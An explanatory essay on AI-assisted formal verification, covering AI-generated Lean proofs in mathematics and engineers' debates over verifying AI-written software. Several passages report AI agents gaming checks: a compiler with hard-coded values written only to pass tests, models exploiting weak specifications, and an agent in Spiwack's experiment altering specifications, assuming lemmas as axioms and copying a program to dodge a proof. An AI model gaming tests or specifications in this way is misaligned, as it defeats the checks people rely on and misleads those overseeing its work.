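1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the flow of a fluid without viscosity can break down in finite time, even with no outside force. AI helped heavily, but the written proof is readable.
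2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for fluids with viscosity, which the Navier–Stokes equations describe. (OpenAI's earlier proof had needed an outside force.) The strategy is clear. They found an approximate solution by computer, one that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and then proved that there is an exact solution near it. The paper still needs a proper write-up.
3. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

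All three have Lean proofs, but mathematicians can learn far more from the first than from the third. Even Alpöge does not fully understand the mathematics in the Riemann proof. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that he called the AI's ordinary-language version an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'" and that he plans to write a proper paper after simplifying the argument. Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

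DeMillo and Lipton argue that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. This is true for someone who looks only at the verdict, but the Lean files also contain the whole argument, which people can study. Sernau's team soon found a much shorter version, and Rubinstein was already writing a guide. Tao also notes that mathematicians can ask Alpöge about the proof, which they can't do when a model has worked alone from one prompt.

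The argument can matter even when the answer is certain, because for some problems the answer was never the main reason to study them. Tao (2026) pointed out in September that engineers already simulate fluids well, and that a proof either way on the Navier–Stokes problem would not transform weather forecasting. Mathematicians hoped that solving the problem would lead to further advances. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could ruin the problem as a source of such advances, and DeMillo and Lipton think the danger is that people will stop looking for more illuminating proofs.

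Some writers conclude that mathematicians should get credit for different work. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, consider whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people think it has solved chess and Go. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were only ever a proxy for human understanding, and proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit people used to earn by solving an open problem. This seems sensible, although universities would find it harder to judge whether an explanation is compelling than whether a theorem is new.

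### Friedman's sceptic

Benjamin Friedman's essay on Proofs and Prompts gives a careful account of what a reader loses by accepting a certificate without reading the proof. Friedman argues that mathematicians test a claim by trying to refute it. One example, from the writer David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Anyone who tries to picture a line crossing it three times will fail, and that failure will convince them of the claim.

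Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean is an excellent mechanical sceptic. But if a model writes the proof and Lean checks it, no person takes part in the dialogue, and someone who reads only the result has not tested any of the proof. Friedman therefore calls believing a Lean-checked result an appeal to authority.

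By that standard, mathematicians do not know most of the theorems they use. They relied on the classification of finite simple groups before Axiom formalised it, even though no single person had fully understood the proof. *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) interviews a mathematician who describes ordinary proofs as arguments that people hope are correct because many others have tried them. Relying on Lean means trusting a proof checker instead of other mathematicians, and the checker is usually more reliable for correctness.

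Friedman's point about training is harder to answer. Friedman described a research problem to a well-known mathematician, who quickly identified conditions that Friedman and an adviser had taken months to find. Friedman attributes the mathematician's speed to many years of forming mental pictures and questioning them. A student who relies on Lean to check ideas instead of questioning them may prove just as many theorems without developing that intuition.

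### Reusing the Fermat proof

Someone who has never read a Lean proof can still use its theorem, as Mathlib's users do every day. "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) did not foresee this. But it works well only if the theorem is general and its definitions match those in other people's work, and much of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was not written for such reuse.

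The part based on Mazur's work is an example. Mazur's theorem implies that no elliptic curve over the rational numbers has a point of prime order greater than 7. Buzzard explains in his September post on Xena that Anthropic's code develops enough of this work to show that no Frey curve has a point of prime order 17 or more. Frey curves come only from solutions to Fermat's equation, so none exist, and the result is useful only for proving Fermat's theorem.

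For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare parts of the code with the papers it was based on. The agents found no mathematical errors, but some results in the code covered only Frey curves, and others used different definitions from the papers. If two projects define the same object differently, somebody has to prove that the definitions agree before either project can use the other's theorems.

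Mathlib's reviewers want general results, shared definitions and proofs that other people can maintain, so they would probably not accept the Fermat code as it stands. Its layout suited the agents, and by Ullrich's count it has about seven times as many files as Mathlib. Reviewing its 13 million lines would also take more than 40 years at the rate Mathlib has grown, which is roughly 2.5 million lines in about nine years.

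Models can write more reusable code when asked, as they did for Muñoz-Lahoz's library on Banach lattices. Anthropic's agents instead had the goal of proving one theorem.

### When the code underneath changes

A Lean project records which versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses, and anyone can install those versions and build it again. Combining an old project with newer work is harder. An update may have renamed a lemma or changed what `simp` does, so a proof can fail even though its theorem is still true. Small repairs are sometimes enough, as they were for Artificial Wasteland's files.

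Software is harder to keep verified because the program itself changes. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a program that differed by even one line. This is a serious concern for the 123 libraries that Anthropic worked on, because the proofs are about compiled code. Adding a line of C, or just using a newer compiler, can change the instructions and move data to different addresses. A proof of 600,000 lines may no longer apply to the program that people run. But the specification is still that the program never crashes, so a model can try to prove it again.

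Starting again may take less work than repairing the old proof. Anthropic's researchers can now redo the whole Fermat formalisation in 30 hours. If models could do the same for software, proofs would become like compiled code, which programmers regenerate after every change and almost never read. ACDC's repairs to compilers and their proofs are encouraging, but a test on a system that people have developed over many years, such as seL4, would be more convincing. It would measure how often a model can restore the proof after an ordinary change, and how much work that takes.

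Reading still matters when the model fails. seL4's developers knew its invariants, so they could work out which ones a new feature had broken. Gavran notes that people already have a poor understanding of the programs AI agents write. If nobody has read the program or the proof, a maintainer faced with an unsolved goal may not know whether the proof needs another lemma or the program has a bug. Maintainers can prepare for this without reading 600,000 lines. They would be wise to have the model list the main invariants in plain language, and to read that list before anything breaks.

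## Why do some software engineers doubt the approach?

In December 2025 Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted that AI would soon make formal verification common in the software industry. A year later many engineers still disagree. Most accept that models can write proofs, but doubt that ordinary software has much worth proving or that anyone will write the specifications.

Doubts about formal verification are older than language models. Wayne (2019) responded in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* to people who thought that verification cost too much, or that a website did not need the same care as an aeroplane.

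### The case for verifying AI-written code

Kleppmann gives three reasons for the prediction:

1. Verification is about to become much cheaper, because models can write the proofs.
2. AI-written code creates a new need for it, because people could skip reviewing code that comes with a proof.
3. A proof checker is precise, which makes up for the unreliability of language models.

The first reason is cost. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. Suppose testing leaves a 5% chance of a bug that would cost a company $20,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so spending $50,000 of a specialist's time on a proof would be a waste, but spending $200 on computing for one would be worthwhile. The company may also be underestimating the loss, because users bear much of the damage from bugs.

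Kleppmann concedes that somebody still has to get the specification right, but considers this far easier than writing a proof by hand. Programmers could then ignore the generated code, as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) argues that people cannot review code as fast as models write it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review even though the code was written at human speed. De Moura also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who admitted to accepting a model's changes without reading them.

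De Moura argues that tests are not enough, because a model can write code just to pass them. He reports that a 100,000-line C compiler, which Anthropic's agents had recently built in two weeks, contained fixed values whose only purpose was to satisfy the test suite. A proof covers every input, so a model cannot pass by memorising answers, but it can still exploit a weak specification, as some of the models Tan trained did.

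De Moura created Lean, so he has an interest in its success. But Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, also recommends combining AI with formal specifications and proofs, arguing that programs are useful only if they are at least very close to correct.

### "Most software has no specification"

Keles made this objection in "Test, don't (just) verify", also published in December 2025. Protocols, data formats and well-known algorithms usually have a precise description. Most other programs do not have even an informal one. Their code is the only complete account of what they do, so a verifier has nothing to compare it with.

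Some requirements are also hard to state in formal language. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form. A program can check that the warning is there, but "prominent" has no mathematical definition. Matsakis, who helped to design Rust, is nonetheless enthusiastic about Lean and Verus and expects to use them a lot more.

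The best reply is that a useful proof does not need a complete specification. Nobody had to describe what the 123 open-source libraries were for in order to prove that their test programs never crash. Business software has simple rules too. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, suggests that a payment system should never lose money during a transfer. In Lean this might read:

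```
theorem transfer_keeps_total (a b : AccountId) (amount : Nat)
    (l : Ledger) :
    total (transfer a b amount l) = total l
```

A transfer of any amount between any two accounts leaves the ledger's total unchanged. A `transfer` function that did nothing would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem does not show that the payment system works. It does rule out a bug that creates or destroys money, and the rule is unlikely to change when the company redesigns its website.

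The objection is therefore good against claims to have verified a whole application, but much weaker against proving a few important facts about one.

### "Writing the specification is as hard as writing the program"

In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) tested the approach by trying to write almost nothing but specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. An agent had to write nearly all the code, and all the proofs, in Rocq. The conditions were favourable, since Spiwack has a PhD in the subject and chose a problem with a fairly clear specification.

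The requirement for the solver itself was simple, but proving it depended on an invariant about 50 lines long. Spiwack at first got parts of the invariant wrong or left them out. Each time, the agent spent a long time proving the faulty version or failing to prove it, and then they tried again. The code that reads the input and handles commands had no real specification.

Spiwack also had to keep reading the generated code, because the specification did not cover how the algorithm worked, and the agent would make the code worse if that made a proof easier. The agent altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms, and once it copied the entire program to avoid proving a change correct.

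The work went considerably faster than writing both the program and its proof by hand, but probably slower than writing just the program by hand. Spiwack often used up a week's allowance of tokens in under two days, and guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code. This was one small project, and Spiwack, who works for a consultancy, acknowledges a commercial interest in the view that specifications need experts.

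Beginners have a different problem, which is that the specifications they write with AI may include useless checks. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026), Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, looked at specifications that people had written with AI in TLA+ and Alloy, two languages for describing how a system may behave. One example, for a program that imports data, defines an import as allowed if the data is signed or the policy accepts unsigned data. It then checks that an import is not allowed if the data is unsigned and the policy does not accept unsigned data. This check restates the definition, so it could never have found a bug in the system.

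Wayne contrasts this with a specification by Cheng Huang, who knows TLA+ well and also used AI. It required every strict read from a storage system to return data at least as new as any earlier completed write. A system might break that rule only after several steps, for instance if one server answers a request before a write on another server has reached it. Wayne thinks properties like this make formal methods worth the effort, and that models rarely come up with them unless an expert is asking. Cutting the training an engineer needs from 80 hours to 20 would be a big change, but Wayne was not sure that AI cuts it by more than five hours.

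Kleppmann replies that a specification is much easier to write than a proof. This does not fully answer the objection, because engineers who do not verify anything now will compare writing a program and a specification with writing only the program.

De Moura argues that a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. Suppose a shop wants to know which run of consecutive days made the most profit, and its daily profits were 3, −5, 4, −1 and 6. The slow program adds up every possible run and keeps the largest total, which is 4 − 1 + 6 = 9. Five days have only 15 runs, but a million days have about 500 billion. A faster program finds the answer in one pass through the list. If a model writes the fast program and proves that it always gives the same answer as the slow one, a person has to read only the slow one.

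This works well for compression, databases and other software in which people have traded simplicity for speed. It helps much less with a payroll system, because most of the difficulty is in the tax and overtime rules, and even a simple version would contain nearly all of them.

A model could also write the specification from a request in English. Matsakis describes a project at Amazon that tracks which groups of servers use which software. If program A replaces program B, which had replaced program C, a group that uses C must also count towards A, but only once, even if two chains of replacements lead from C to A. Matsakis would trust an agent to formalise this rule because the task is tedious and not very complex. That may be right for a single rule, but the SWE-Proof results suggest that somebody still needs to check the specifications that agents write.

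### "Requirements change faster than proofs"

Many teams change their minds every few weeks about what a program should do. One programmer recalled in an online discussion that the only formal specification they ever received at work was finished when 90% of the code already existed. Matsakis also warns against too much rigour at the start of a project, when it helps to leave some details loose.

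Spiwack is sceptical about generating whole programs, but was most impressed by an agent's help with changing verified code. Such changes used to be very slow, as they were for seL4. After a change, older automatic tools report each broken proof and leave the rest to the user. The agent found that a lemma was missing from another file, added it, and worked through the broken proofs. When something could no longer be proved, it produced a counterexample and explained it. Spiwack concludes that agents clearly help people change code that is already verified.

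lean-zip shows how far this can go when the requirement stays fixed. Lorica reports that after many rewrites by agents, it compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds in one benchmark, against 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, although it used more memory and some other libraries were faster still.

But lean-zip's central theorem did not have to change. If a shop decides to refund delivery charges as well, the old theorem about refunds is wrong, and repairing its proof won't show what the new theorem should be. Models have made proofs easier to update, but they have helped less with deciding what the software should do.

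### "The bugs are in the parts nobody proves"

In online discussions, developers of ordinary web applications often complain that a proof would cover only a small part of their code. In an online shop, for example, the logic that decides whether to approve a refund may be a small part of the program. Most of the rest sends requests to a database and a payment company, or displays the results, so a proof about the refund logic does not show that the customer got the money.

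Defenders answer that a proof can rest on assumptions about how outside systems behave. A team could assume that each payment request either succeeds or fails, prove that the shop refunds each customer exactly once under that assumption, and test the connection to the payment company separately. This narrows down where a bug can be, but a mistaken assumption can still hide one. Suppose the payment company sends the money but its reply gets lost. The shop's program treats the missing reply as a failure, tries again, and pays the customer twice. The proof is still valid, but it rests on the false assumption that a request that looks like a failure sent no money.

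There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Keles cites research on failures in formally verified distributed systems, which run on several computers at once. The research found that wrong assumptions about the unverified parts were the likely cause.

De Moura expects verification to help with such boundaries. If every component comes with a proof that it meets a shared specification, developers can combine them and know that the result is correct. Ordinary tests don't give this assurance, because two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together.

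A commenter in regulator's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, a forum thread about de Moura's essay, replied that proven components, too, often fail when combined. For example, two mail programs might each be proved to forward every message to the address its owner has chosen. If Alice forwards to Bob and Bob forwards to Alice, both programs meet their specifications but no message ever arrives. De Moura's claim holds only if the shared specification includes the property that matters for the whole system, here that every message reaches somebody, and someone proves that the parts together guarantee it.

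Combining proofs is also technically difficult at present. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* supports verification, but concedes that verified systems are still rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another. Researchers have dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C alone, so a proof that uses one may be useless to a project that uses another.

A November 2026 experiment gives some support to both sides. Raft is a method for keeping identical records on several servers, and researchers proved years ago that it works. But Antithesis, which sells testing software, kept finding bugs in every major Raft library it tested, because the libraries had changed or extended the method. In Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne set out to verify what two of these libraries do.

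Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a TLA+ model of each library from its code. Padhye and Wayne then alternated between three kinds of check: model checking to explore the model's possible states, test runs to see whether the real library behaved as the model predicted, and proof attempts to find gaps in the reasoning. Each kind exposed bugs in the code or mistakes in the model, which they fixed until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the model. The proofs cover Raft's core guarantees, such as the guarantee that two servers cannot win the same election.

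As the sceptics would expect, the earlier proof of Raft had not protected people who used these libraries. But a new proof about the design the libraries actually use helped to find and remove real bugs. The evidence that the running code matches that design still comes from tests. People also had to choose which features to model and had to review the properties, so Wayne's doubts from March about beginners may still apply.

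### "Tests give most of the benefit for less"

Engineers who make this argument often have property-based testing in mind. In an ordinary test, the programmer picks an input and writes down the right answer. In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule and the computer generates inputs that might break it. With Hypothesis, a popular tool for Python, the rule that reversing a list twice gives back the original looks like this:

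```
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_reverse_twice(xs):
    assert rev(rev(xs)) == xs
```

This is the same claim as the theorem `rev_rev`, which needed induction and an extra lemma to prove in Lean. Hypothesis tests it without a proof by running the function on many random lists and reporting any list that breaks the rule.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, estimated that about a million developers use the library. Language models can now write property-based tests too. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out what should be true of a piece of code and then tests whether it is. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages.

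Keles adds that tests can answer questions for which nobody has a good formal model. An engineer can find out which of two programs runs faster on a particular chip by timing both. A proof would need a mathematical model of the chip's caches and of how the chip predicts which instructions come next.

Tests can also show that a statement is false, whereas a failed proof attempt may only mean that nobody has found the proof. This is partly why Rocq users have a random testing tool, QuickChick.

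The usual answer is that engineers can't tell from testing when to stop. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that testing tools find plenty of problems, but nobody can be sure that one more isn't "lurking there". SQLite, a database that runs on nearly every phone, has millions of tests, and Keles notes that researchers still find bugs in it.

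Attempting a proof can also expose bugs that other methods miss, as it did in Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries. Category Labs verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a very high effort setting. Neither project compared proof with spending the same money on more testing, which is the comparison a manager would want.

Even so, whether a proof is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bug could do. In an encryption library or a blockchain, one remaining bug can be a disaster, so a proof is worth a lot. For a page that lists a shop's opening hours, even another afternoon of testing is probably too much. Matsakis expects people to skip a proof that costs more than the mistake it would prevent, which is the same economic reasoning Kleppmann uses to argue in favor of proofs.

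### What Keles changed his mind about

Keles began the first essay by claiming that AI "is making" formal verification go mainstream. In the second, "Formal Verification is Not Verifiable", published on 13 November 2026, Keles writes that AI "has" done so. Between the two essays, new verification companies multiplied, and the people who run several leading AI coding tools began to talk about formal verification.

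Some of the objections from 2025 had become less important, including the one about speed. Proof assistants traditionally represent the number 3 as "the number after the number after the number after 0", which is convenient for proofs, but adding a million to a million then takes about a million steps. Keles had recommended proving a simple version of a program correct and using random tests to compare it with a fast one. The team behind Cedar, Amazon's system for deciding which users may do what, works this way. Proofs about machine code, like those for Signal, avoid the problem because they cover the fast program directly, an approach Keles praises.

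Another objection was that a prover could waste days trying to prove a false statement. Provers such as Maestro now look for counterexamples while they work on a proof, though they do not always find one.

In 2025, Keles's main worry was that nobody can mechanically check whether a formal specification matches a description in English. Keles had the same main worry in 2026, that outsiders have no easy way to judge the definitions and models behind a proof. Anyone can easily check a bug report by running the program and seeing it fail. A proof is harder to check because it makes a claim about every possible input, and one mistake in a definition can ruin it.

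The second essay also asks people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to name the property and the program instead, as in "we proved that this decoder never crashes". When specialists described seL4 as verified, others could assume that they had proved something substantial, because the work took years and went through peer review. That assumption is no longer safe because, Keles guesses, AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand.

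Cryspen's critics had made the same complaint about marketing in February. The maintainer of Hypothesis, who likes formal verification, also thinks many papers claim too much for it. Defenders can reply that a misleading label is a fault in the advertising, and that good announcements already list their assumptions. Chaudhuri and colleagues, for example, give the size of the specifications and processor model that their Signal proofs rely on. Keles cites that project as a good example, and so seems to want every project to do the same.

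Keles remains optimistic about verifying the parts of a system that have clear rules, and compares them to a car's engine. User interfaces are more like the seats, where comfort and taste matter and no formula determines what is correct. Both essays make this point.

### Boris Cherny's 16 fixes

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted about an experiment with the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building applications on top of Claude. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes, which fixed bugs including race conditions. (A race condition is a bug that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order.)

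Some people who replied to the post took it as evidence that verification now needed only one prompt. Others thought that everyone involved was pretending and that nobody knew what the proofs established.

In a post for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification and security audits, Tolmach and Klaus call the backlash "half right". They agree that the bugs were real and call the method excellent for finding them. But they share the critics' concern about what they call vibe-formalisation, in which a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and no person reviews the first two.

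Their main example of a bad formal model comes from a benchmark called SysMoBench. Its developers asked Claude for a TLA+ description of the Raft code in etcd, a widely used distributed database. Claude's description passed every check, but it closely matched the one in the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, had a subtler error. The real program keeps one vote per server and overwrites it when the server votes again, but the model kept all the votes. Descriptions by leading language models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

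As with the Lean copies of CPython's functions, an inaccurate model does much less harm in a bug hunt than in a proof of correctness, so Cherny's fixes can be real even though, as Lorica also points out, nobody has proved the whole SDK correct.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model with a fixed program instead of a language model, because a faulty translation rule then needs fixing only once. Failing that, developers can test the formal model against the real program, as the CPython projects did. The advice is sensible, but Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in it because their company does this kind of work. Cherny's employer also has a commercial interest, since it sells the model that found the bugs.

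Other programmers have turned Cherny's method into a tool. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on for several coding agents, had about 2,500 downloads a month in late November. It models only selected parts of a program, tests each property against deliberate mistakes, and traces every counterexample back to a line of code. According to its documentation, a passing check shows only that the stated properties hold under the stated assumptions.

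### Matsakis's evidence files

Many engineers verify only part of their code. They use property-based tests widely and save proofs for the parts where a bug would do the most damage. Microsoft, for instance, is verifying parts of its encryption library SymCrypt. Lorica advises most teams to look for bugs first and add guarantees later.

Matsakis has proposed something for requirements that nobody can formalise, or that are not worth the trouble. A small experimental tool, Habeas Codicem, works as follows:

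1. The team writes its requirements in ordinary English, such as the one about a prominent warning.
2. For each requirement, an agent has to write an evidence file. It explains why the program meets the requirement and lists the functions and tests that the explanation relies on.
3. Whenever someone changes the program, an automatic check confirms that every requirement has a file and that the listed code is still the same.
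4. If the code has changed, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider its explanation.

Suppose the evidence for the warning cites a function that draws a red box at the top of each form. If a programmer later edits that function, the check will fail until an agent has looked at the requirement again, so the team cannot forget about it. Other agents can also reread old explanations and may notice something the first one missed. Matsakis calls this a correctness ratchet because the program should get closer to its requirements over time.

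The automatic check doesn't test whether the explanation is correct, so an agent can pass it with a persuasive but wrong explanation. An evidence file is therefore much weaker than a proof. But it can cover requirements that a proof can't, and the check is quick and uses few resources.

### How many people use it?

Public data show growing interest in verification but give little evidence of its use in ordinary software. In February de Moura counted more than 200,000 people who had installed Lean's programming environment and over 8,000 projects containing Lean code on the code-sharing site GitHub. By June the Lean project reported more than 250,000 installations and over 9,000 projects that depend on Lean, and listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. The installation counts include mathematicians, students and people who tried Lean once. Gavran points to a large rise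 in Google searches for formal verification over two years, which is a measure of curiosity rather than use. Wayne found the word "Claude" in 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub, but many that beginners had written with AI checked nothing useful.

Some of verification's strongest supporters see little change in everyday practice. In June, Hansen (2026) wrote in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that existing tools had made no noticeable impact on the wider culture of software engineering. Hansen dismisses the hope that language models will fix this by themselves, because even if they could write every proof, engineers would first have to know that proven code is possible and be comfortable enough with it to ask for it. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, agrees that a mainstream verifiable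 language is needed. Kleppmann had predicted that culture would soon hold verification back more than technology would.

Verification is now a mainstream topic, as Keles says, but not yet a mainstream practice, as Hansen and Galois say. The rest of the dispute rests mostly on experience and argument. Spiwack built one program, Cherny described one experiment, and most of the companies involved sell either proofs or tests. Better evidence would come from a study in which similar teams built similar software, some using proofs and others spending the same budget on testing, and researchers counted the bugs that reached users.
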